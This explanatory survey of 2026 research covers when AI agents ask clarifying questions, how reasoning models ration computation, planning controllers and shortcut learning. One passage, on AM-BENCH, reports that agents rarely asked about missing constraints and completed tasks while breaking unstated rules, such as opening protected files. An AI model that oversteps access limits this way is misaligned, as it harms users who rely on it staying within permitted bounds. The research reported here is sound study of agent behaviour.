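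This is surprising, because "a specific shade of blue" contains more information than no colour at all. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while agents may notice when a detail is missing entirely. An agent that reads "blue" can pick a shade and carry on. But the test used a single model and did not measure whether the agent had noticed that information was missing, so this explanation is tentative.

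### How long an answer stays useful

An assistant can ask a question too early as well as too late. Suppose it is 70 per cent sure which format a manager wants. Asking takes 5 units of effort, and each step of work takes 1. After four steps, the assistant will open a folder that has a 60 per cent chance of settling the matter. If it asks at once, it uses 5 units. If it opens the folder first and asks only if that doesn't help, the question adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 units on average. The 30 per cent chance of having to redo four steps adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, for a total of 3.2. If the assistant instead waits until step 20 to ask when the folder doesn't help, the average total rises to 5.1.

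Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, describe the loss from waiting with a simple limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of receiving the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depended on that information. If a quarter of the steps depended on it, at most three-quarters of the value is left. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those steps, as with a sent email, but an agent can often undo its work on a computer program by editing it again.

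An experiment on the effect of timing used 84 of the altered tasks and switched off the agents' ability to ask. A message supplied the missing information partway through, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Timing is given as a percentage of the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

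| Missing information | Full instructions | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input (MCP-Atlas) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped almost as much after 10 per cent of the work as at the start, but did not help after 70 per cent. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without being told this, all three models produced a different format. When told halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five steps to change it. After 90 per cent of the work, all three had finished in the wrong format.

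Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing input data stays useful for longer, until about halfway through the work, because agents can find some of it themselves. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can look through the database. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Supplying the data halfway through raised success by only 0.03, or about one case in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying even a missing goal after 90 per cent of the work still raised success by 0.25.

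The results of Gulati and colleagues contradict their abstract's claim that clarification of any kind after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a missing constraint after 90 per cent of the work succeeded in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for agents that never learned it. The other three kinds of information also helped at that point. Across all three benchmarks, success with clarification this late was lower than without it in only two of the eleven combinations of benchmark and missing information, and in one of those two the difference was one percentage point.

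However, SWE-Bench Pro is not a perfect test of the effect of late information. Some models with full instructions finished a task in a single step, and in those cases the message arrived after the first step in all five conditions. This may make late information look more useful than it is. An agent well into a task should probably still ask for missing information if it can revise its work, though it would have done better to ask earlier.

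In a separate test on TheAgentCompany, the researchers let three models decide whether to ask questions, running 100 sessions with each. Although the prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing, GPT-5.2 asked in only 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through the task and Sonnet 50 per cent.

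Gulati and colleagues consider this far too late for questions about goals, but their evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, since agents succeeded in only 20 per cent of cases even with full instructions. How often models ask also depends heavily on the set-up. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on the same benchmark, with a different selection of tasks and a different prompt, and the models asked in 87, 79 and 32 per cent of attempts.

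### Which gaps lead agents to ask

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. (OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5.6 models.) Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it reads. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context (including input data) or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. To succeed, an agent had to complete the task without breaking any of the original rules.

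The agents could ask questions but got no replies. To estimate the effect of replies, the researchers took every run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete version. This assumes that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would make full use of it. The table combines 20,160 runs.

| What was unclear | Completed | Succeeded | Agent asked | Estimated success with replies |
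|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in all three categories, whereas Gemini 3 Flash did worse with vague wording in the earlier study. The two studies altered their instructions in different ways, and this one has far more data. Its results still support part of Pu and colleagues' explanation, because agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one, so a missing goal does seem easier to notice. If agents received replies to their questions, estimated success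 would be higher for missing goals than for ambiguous ones.

Agents rarely asked about missing constraints. An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but an agent can finish a job while breaking a rule it wasn't told about. When a constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with full instructions, and every completed task involved a violation.

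The success rate of zero needs careful interpretation because the researchers scored agents against rules the agents had never seen. In a scheduling task, for example, the complete instructions prohibited opening certain protected files. The altered version left out this rule and encouraged agents to use any validation material that looked useful, so an agent that opened the files was doing roughly what its instructions suggested. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well agents guess unstated rules in ordinary work, but it does show that users can't rely on agents to ask about them. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may open.

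Agents used the most computation when the context was unclear, apparently because they searched through possible sources. They averaged 181,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) in these cases, compared with 107,000 when everything was clear.

A model that follows complete instructions well may perform poorly with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest averages across the altered versions. Whether an agent asked depended on the harness, which is the software around the model, as well as the model itself. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 per cent of altered runs on average, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. A company that wants its agents to ask more often may therefore get better results by changing the harness than by changing the model.

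### Training agents to ask useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask, by rewarding questions that turn out to help. Three studies from 2026 did this with small models and simulated users. A simulated user replies at once, has the relevant facts and never gets tired of questions, so the results may overstate how well the methods work with people.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a version of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, to answer questions about financial tables. One question was about the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked the user for more context, learned nothing new and gave a wrong answer. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

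Their method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for when to ask and how. For the timing, the model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one, and gets nothing for answering a clear question directly. The reward for how it asks depends on how much the reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

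A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities, so the measure doesn't change during training. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reply only repeats the question, the gain is close to zero.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
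| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for timing | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| CIGAsk with both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

The trained model is much better at picking out ambiguous questions, but most of its requests for clarification may still be unnecessary. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this data set are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly 60 per cent of its requests would be about clear questions. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

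A question can also fail because the user doesn't know the answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually say which version of the program they have, but not what was happening in its memory. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports before another program tries to repair the code. They rewarded it for asking questions that the report didn't already answer, that were specific to the bug, that the user could answer, and that sought information that tends to make repairs succeed. Error messages were the most useful kind of information in their analysis, though the ranking was uncertain.

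CLARITI was tested on 250 reports, with GPT-5 playing the user. The repair program fixed 22.4 per cent of the faults without any questions and 41.6 per cent when it had the complete reports. It fixed 36.8 per cent with CLARITI's questions and 35.6 per cent with GPT-5's. The difference was only three faults, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4 per cent, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by giving the repair program useless material to read. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 per cent. An earlier version of the model had a slightly higher share, 38 per cent, but a success rate of just 24.2 per cent, perhaps because it asked too few questions,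 only 1.5 per report.

Like any other computation, a question can be informative without affecting the choice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of a program choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle it. The researchers therefore reward an agent for better results and not for the information it collects. They define the value of asking about a topic z at a point h in a conversation as

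g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the average result if the agent asks about z and then continues, and V is the average result if it carries on as it otherwise would, including any questions it would have asked anyway. During training, the agent completes the task several times from the same point, sometimes after asking and sometimes not, and the difference in results gives an estimate of g. A second program learns to predict these values, and once training is over, it has the agent ask only if the predicted value is above zero.

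With Qwen3-4B, another small model, this method solved 63.7 per cent of travel-planning tasks. The best alternative solved 50.5 per cent and the untrained model 26.7 per cent. The method scored 84.0 per cent on a test of whether an agent recognises that an instruction is incomplete, compared with 77.5 per cent for the best alternative. It had the highest average in all ten settings, although in some the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

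The value of a question also changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time without asking about the arrival deadline and 80 per cent of the time if it asks first. The question is then worth 20 percentage points. If the agent later learns to find the deadline in the user's calendar, it may succeed 80 per cent of the time without asking, and the question is worth nothing. When the researchers stopped updating the predicted values partway through training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in all six settings they tested.

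## How AI reasoning models spend computation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It produces this text one token at a time, and every token takes another round of computation, so 8,000 tokens of reasoning take roughly eight times as much computation as 1,000. Users and developers can cap the number of tokens. Below the cap, the model usually sets the length itself by writing a marker that ends its reasoning. Users and developers can also use more computation by having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer, or by having it check and revise its work.

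Longer reasoning often improves answers, but not always by enough to justify the computation. According to *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a model overthinks if it continues when further reasoning is no longer worth the computation, and underthinks if it stops while more reasoning would still be worthwhile. Length alone is therefore not a sign of overthinking, because a hard problem may need 10,000 tokens, and a weak model may need far more than a strong one for the same problem.

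Researchers can find some overthinking by interrupting a model and asking for its answer. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Thinking* that models often keep reasoning when they could already give the right answer. Researchers can check this against an answer key, but the model has to decide whether to keep reasoning without knowing if its current answer is right.

### Answering now or continuing

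Chu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning*, measured what a model gains or loses by continuing. They gave 1,819 maths problems to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small open models (models that anyone can download and run), and froze the reasoning every 256 tokens. At each of these points, they made the model answer at once. They also had it continue from exactly the same text for another 256 tokens, four separate times, and answer after each. Their measure of the value of continuing is

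M = 1,000 × (average correctness after continuing − correctness now) ÷ average tokens used

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the immediate answer is wrong, one of the four continuations gets it right, and each continuation takes 300 tokens, including the answer. Then M is 1,000 × 0.25 ÷ 300, or about 0.83 right answers per 1,000 tokens. If the immediate answer is right and one continuation spoils it, M is −0.83.

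On problems held back for the final test, a single continuation corrected 26.6 per cent of Qwen3's wrong answers and 18.9 per cent of DeepSeek's. It also made 1.4 per cent of Qwen3's right answers wrong, and 1.9 per cent of DeepSeek's. At these average rates, continuing lowers Qwen3's expected accuracy whenever the current answer has less than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, even if the extra computation is ignored. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 9 per cent. Some of these losses may be temporary, since a model that moves away from a right answer during a 256-token continuation could return to it later.

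Longer continuations repaired more answers but gained less per token. Raising the length from 128 to 512 tokens increased Qwen3's repair rate from 19 to 36 per cent and left its rate of spoiled answers about the same. The average gain fell from 0.137 to 0.090 right answers per 1,000 tokens.

An obvious policy is to continue whenever the current answer is probably wrong. This ignores whether the model can mend it. If q is the probability that the answer is wrong, r the chance of repairing a wrong answer and d the chance of spoiling a right one, the expected gain from continuing is

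q × r − (1 − q) × d

Suppose two half-finished solutions are each 80 per cent likely to be wrong, and d is 2 per cent. In the first, the model has made an arithmetic error and has a 50 per cent chance of correcting it, so the expected gain from continuing is 0.396. In the second, it has misunderstood the problem and has a 5 per cent chance of correcting that, so the expected gain is 0.036. Continuing is worth eleven times as much in the first case, although both solutions are equally likely to be wrong.

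Chu and colleagues then tested whether a program could exploit this difference. The program repeatedly chose which of 372 problems should get the next 256 tokens from a shared supply. They scored it by its average accuracy as the supply was used up. Choosing problems only by how likely their current answers were to be wrong beat taking the problems in turn by 1.8 per cent for Qwen3 and 1.6 per cent for DeepSeek. Methods that also predicted whether more tokens would correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one brought no reliable further gain for Qwen3, and the better of them added 0.7 per cent for DeepSeek.

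Some wrong answers can be repaired and others can't, but it is hard to tell which from the reasoning itself. The most useful sign was how often the model's recent answers had matched its current one. Using this sign to pick the repairable answer from a random pair, one repairable and one not, would work only about two-thirds of the time. Better signals can take too many tokens. Comparing four parallel attempts seemed a good guide for DeepSeek, but when Chu and colleagues counted the tokens for the three extra attempts, average accuracy fell from 0.819 to 0.672.

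The program also considered only the next step. On small groups of problems, a version with perfect information about what the next 256 tokens would achieve averaged 0.820 for Qwen3. A version that also had the results of all later steps, and used them to plan, averaged 0.902. Some reasoning helps only after several steps, as when an assistant needs two cues to change its conclusion.

### When uncertainty points the wrong way

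Many methods for rationing computation have a model reason more when it is less certain. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on AI agents doing multi-step tasks. At each step, an agent could either act at once or first use extra computation to try out and compare several options. The researchers ran both choices from the same point, measured the difference in results, and correlated it with the agent's uncertainty about its next token. The table shows the correlations for four of the six tasks. A positive correlation means extra computation helped more when the agent was less certain.

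| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by looking up facts (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Writing programs (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Only the shopping task gave the same sign for all three models. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* attributes the differences in sign to two reasons an agent can be uncertain. It may have several workable options, and trying them out will help, or it may lack the information it needs, so that its simulations start from the same faulty picture and may make matters worse.

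If p is the share of situations of the unhelpful kind, the overall correlation is roughly

β − (α + β) × p

where β is the strength of the positive relationship in the helpful situations and α the strength of the negative one in the rest. With α and β both at 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when a quarter of situations are unhelpful and −0.2 when three-quarters are. A model that knows more will meet fewer unhelpful situations, which could explain why the sign changes between models on the same task.

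The researchers tested this by changing how much evidence Qwen3-4B had on HotpotQA. Supplying the relevant facts raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as the explanation predicts. Restricting the facts should have made the correlation more negative, but it rose to +0.12. Only half of the experiment supports the explanation, although the reversals in the table don't depend on the explanation being right.

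A negative correlation shows only that extra computation helps less when the agent is uncertain, not that it does harm. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B succeeded 49 per cent of the time without extra computation and 97 per cent with it at every step. But on FEVER, one method that had the model vote on when to compute more used 16 times as many tokens as acting at once and lowered success from 37 to 32 per cent. On Plancraft, a crafting game, acting at once succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time, while none of seven methods for rationing extra computation exceeded 23.3 per cent.

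This conflicts with the classical assumption that free computation never hurts on average, which relies on the agent being able to ignore worthless results. These agents used the same model to propose actions and to judge them, so an error in how the model represented the situation could affect both. Such an agent can't count on recognising which results to ignore.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues had each agent use extra computation at random steps during a trial period, and recorded when it helped. They then fitted a simple rule that adds up weighted features of the situation, such as uncertainty and the number of steps taken. The weights can be positive or negative, so uncertainty can favour extra computation in one setting and acting at once in another. Compared with six methods that fix the direction or the budget in advance, the rule had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 17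 of 18 combinations of task and model. On Plancraft with Qwen3-4B, though, its success rate of 23.3 per cent was lower than that of never using extra computation.

### Stopping rules and controllers

A model that reasons about a single question also needs a rule for stopping. The usual one is to stop when the model's confidence reaches a threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 may allow 2 per cent of answers to be wrong in one setting and 15 per cent in another. In *Conformal Thinking*, the user chooses an acceptable error rate and an algorithm finds the threshold. It works as follows:

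1. Collect sample questions with known answers, and record the model's confidence and current answer at regular points in its reasoning.
2. For each possible threshold, compute how often the model would stop with a wrong answer.
3. Add a margin to this error rate, because a small sample may be lucky.
4. Discard every threshold whose adjusted error rate is above the limit.
5. Of the rest, choose the one that wastes the fewest steps after the model first reaches the right answer.

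The margin matters because a threshold can do well on a small sample by chance. A threshold with a true error rate of 10 per cent, for example, would give 4 or fewer wrong answers on 50 sample questions (8 per cent or less) 43 per cent of the time. In 40 trials on competition maths problems with Qwen3-8B, thresholds chosen without the margin often led to error rates above the limit on new questions. With the margin, the error rate stayed below the limit.

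A confidence threshold saves nothing on questions the model can't solve, because its confidence never gets high enough and it reasons until the tokens run out. Wang and colleagues therefore add a lower threshold, which rises as the model spends tokens:

λ(w) = l + (u − l) ÷ (1 + e^(−c × (w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens used, B is the maximum, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets when it rises. If the model's confidence is below λ(w), it gives up. For example, if B is 10,000, l is 0, u is 0.9, s is 0.5 and c is 0.001, the model needs only 4 per cent confidence to continue after 2,000 tokens, but 45 per cent after 5,000 and 86 per cent after 8,000.

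The second threshold saved many tokens at similar accuracy when at least half the questions were unsolvable, but added little when three-quarters were solvable. The experiments used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The guarantee assumes that the sample questions resemble the later ones. It still held when the researchers moved between maths and science questions, but the lower threshold worked less well when the sample questions needed much shorter reasoning than the later ones.

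MetaCtrl uses a second model, with 4 billion parameters, to read the reasoning as the first model writes it, whereas a fixed rule uses only a number such as confidence. At paragraph breaks, this controller either lets the first model continue or adds a short piece of text telling it to be more concise, take only the necessary steps, or finish. The controller never contributes to the solution.

Wen and colleagues trained the controller by having it supervise several attempts at the same problem. Each right answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short. Each wrong answer lost 1 point whatever its length, so the controller couldn't gain by cutting the reasoning short and getting a wrong answer. For example, if three correct attempts used 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they would earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1 points.

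The controller raised average accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks from 53.3 to 59.0 per cent with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained on, and cut the number of tokens by 47 per cent. It also worked on two models it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 74.1 per cent with Qwen3-14B, which used 54 per cent fewer tokens, and stayed at about 62 per cent with the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which used 46 per cent fewer. The gains in accuracy suggest that some of the discarded reasoning had been making the models' answers worse.

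Much larger general-purpose models did worse as controllers than the small trained one. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 per cent on one maths benchmark with no controller. The trained controller raised the score to 88.0 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 76.4 by shortening the reasoning too much on hard problems. The small controller also did this before training, when it directed the model to be more concise 87 per cent of the time on the hardest problems. After training, it let the model continue 77 per cent of the time. The large models received only a prompt, so the comparison shows the benefit of training more than any advantage of being small.

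The result also depends on how much the designers value short answers. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus for brevity, the model used even fewer tokens, but its accuracy on the same benchmark fell to 82.0 per cent.

### Sharing one budget among many questions

When questions share a token budget, the more tokens a model spends on one, the fewer it has for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, studied this by giving models exams. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, showed the points for each, and had a single token budget. The model's goal was to earn as many points as possible, and it could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. After the budget ran out, the researchers asked for its answers.

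They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, and counted the tokens each model used on each question. The table shows the rank correlation between token count and each of three features of a question, averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no relationship.

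| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent less and less on the later ones. In a short exam, ignoring the points may be sensible, because a model with enough tokens for every question doesn't have to choose. It makes much less sense with 20 questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on only 8 of those on average, and position still mattered far more than points. (The figures for position allow for differences in difficulty, and those for difficulty allow for position.)

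A better strategy would favour questions that give the most points per token. A question worth 10 points that takes 2,000 tokens gives 5 points per 1,000 tokens, while one worth 12 points that takes 6,000 gives only 2. Fan and colleagues estimated these rates by having each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. In ten-question exams, the questions a model chose to work on matched those with the highest rates no better than chance. Nearly a third of the tokens went on questions that the same model had got wrong even with the 40,960-token limit.

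No model could know these rates in advance, so it would be unfair to expect a perfect choice. But the models also scored lower than they did under an equal division of the budget, which doesn't require knowing the rates. When they received the questions one at a time, each with an equal share of the budget, all seven models scored higher than on the 20-question exam, by 5 percentage points on average. Some of this gain may come from having only one question to read at a time. With five questions, the models scored slightly higher on the shared exam.

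The five smaller models reached more questions when told to plan how they used computation. In 20-question exams, the share of questions they did substantial work on rose from 40 to 54 per cent, and the share they never touched fell from 51 to 32 per cent. But they still followed the order of the exam almost as closely, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro reached no more questions than before. The instruction led most models to spread their effort more evenly, but not to direct it to the questions worth the most points.

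Even small models can take a stated benefit into account. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models with 7 or 8 billion parameters pay for a more powerful way of explaining a series of observations. Whether this was worthwhile depended on the price and on how many predictions remained. Eleven models that answered at once almost entirely ignored the price, even when told how much each prediction would improve. Three models that reasoned first weighed the benefit, the price and the remaining predictions in roughly the right proportions. However, the researchers had to tell them the benefit. When given only the observations, just one of the three finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the benefit.

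In an exam, the model knows how many points each problem is worth but has to estimate how many tokens it will take. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to make this estimate before starting each problem. The model predicts whether the solution will take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or it skips the problem. In the first stage of training, it learned from its own successful solutions, labelled with the number of tokens they had taken. Problems that it failed on every attempt were labelled "skip". In the second stage, it practised on sets of three problems, with 1,024 tokens for each set, and earned a point for a problem only if both its answer and its token prediction were correct.

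The table shows average scores out of 3. The sets in the "harder first" columns contain the same problems as the others, with harder ones placed earlier.

| Model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Harder first, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Harder first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
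| Trained to predict costs too | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement at 1,024 tokens comes from practice with sets of problems, since the version that never predicted token use did slightly better. Predicting token use helped when the budget was half what the model had trained with. It also made the order of the problems nearly irrelevant, whereas order mattered a great deal for the models in Fan and colleagues' exams. But the training taught the model to ration tokens without teaching it to use a generous supply. With 4,096 tokens, Zhao and colleagues' model still scored only about 1.14.

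### Agents that plan their own work

Most of these results come from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and often from maths problems with a single right answer. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were much closer to the frontier, though all now have successors. It also looked at longer work, in which an agent may call a model hundreds of times and has to choose after each result whether to build on it, check it, start again or stop.

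Agents often make this choice in passing, in a single call that includes the whole history of the work. The Meta researchers gave it a process of its own. A controller assigns tasks to workers, which are further calls to the same model or coding agents that use it, and repeats four stages:

1. Assess: update a short summary of what the work has established so far.
2. Propose: list possible next steps without considering whether the budget allows them.
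3. Evaluate: compare the value of each step with the budget that remains.
4. Dispatch: give workers their instructions along with the earlier results they need, or stop and submit an answer.

If a proof looks sound except for one unverified step, for example, the controller might have three workers check that step instead of starting a new proof. The controller reasons about the value of each option in words rather than calculating it. Its calls count toward the same budget as the workers' calls.

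The researchers compared this planning agent with a simpler one that had the same workers and call limit but chose each action in a single call. The limit was 1,200 calls for the programming tasks and 100 for the others. Each cell shows the simpler agent's score, then the planning agent's, in per cent.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
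| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The planning agent scored higher in all twelve comparisons. Some gains are tiny (0.4 points on the long chains of reasoning is about two problems out of 507), but such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be luck. On the programming tasks, the planning agent also beat two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (58.0 per cent with GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (65.5 per cent with Opus 4.8).

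Both agents had the same allowance of calls, but with GPT-5.5 on the programming tasks, the simpler agent stopped after using about 18 per cent of it, while the planning agent used nearly all of it. Part of the planning agent's gain may therefore come from working longer. That can't explain all of it, because extra calls helped the simpler agent little. With Opus 4.8, raising the simpler agent's allowance from 400 to 1,200 calls roughly doubled the number it used, from 376 to 768, but raised its score only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent. Dahal and colleagues found that the planning agent built on its earlier results far more often than the simpler agent did, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the four stages from that of the shorter summary.

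Planning also uses calls that could go to the work itself, so an agent with a short job may do better without planning. With an allowance of 400 calls, the planning agent scored 56.6 per cent on the programming tasks with Opus 4.8, about 6 points lower than the simpler agent.

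## Cues that fail when conditions change

More planning or longer reasoning does little for an agent that relies on the wrong evidence. Many shortcuts work because a cue usually goes with the right answer, and they fail when it no longer does. The take-the-best heuristic and the rules that AI systems learn from data both depend on their environment in this way.

Suppose a company trains a program to choose between two files for each request, using 1,000 past requests. In 950 of them, the right file was the one with "final" in its name, so the program learns to pick that file. The company tests it on 200 other requests from the same months, and the program gets 190 right, or 95 per cent. Then staff start putting "final" in the names of drafts, and the cue points to the right file only half the time. The program's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but a test on old requests still gives 95 per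 cent. Testing on more old requests would measure the earlier accuracy more precisely but would not reveal the drop.

Such a test can also lead the company to choose the wrong program. Suppose a second program reads both files and is right 90 per cent of the time, before and after the change. On the old requests it is less accurate than the first program, which is right 95 per cent of the time. If a share m of later requests comes after the change, the first program's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45m, so the second is better once m is above about 11 per cent.

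### Why training favours such cues

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of reliance shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when the data differ. This definition is narrower than the general sense, in which a shortcut may never fail. Image classifiers of the time could recognise cows on grass but often not on a beach. A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did much worse with scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well whether a patient had pneumonia from how common the disease was there.

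Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Shape would have worked just as well in training, as would size, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the pictures indicated which rule the researchers wanted.

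Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training examples. In the company's case, guessing between the two files is wrong half the time and picking the one called "final" is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the cue removes nine-tenths of the errors. Learning to read the files is much harder and could remove at most the remaining tenth. The exceptions, like rare questions in amortised inference, have little influence on training. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the usual training methods also favour simple rules, and the most common measure of error encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one. More data from the same source rarely helps, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections of pictures too.

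### Judging sentences by their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a clear case in programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that these programs accepted the second sentence whenever all its words appeared in the first. This rule correctly accepts "The actor paid the judge" after "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly accepts it after "The actor was paid by the judge". The standard training set contained 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

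The researchers built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs of sentences, in which the rule is right exactly half the time. The test also covers two narrower rules, one that accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence and one that accepts any complete clause or phrase. The table shows the results for BERT, a leading model of the time that scored 84 per cent on the ordinary test.

| What the rule accepts | Example of a wrong conclusion | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
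|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
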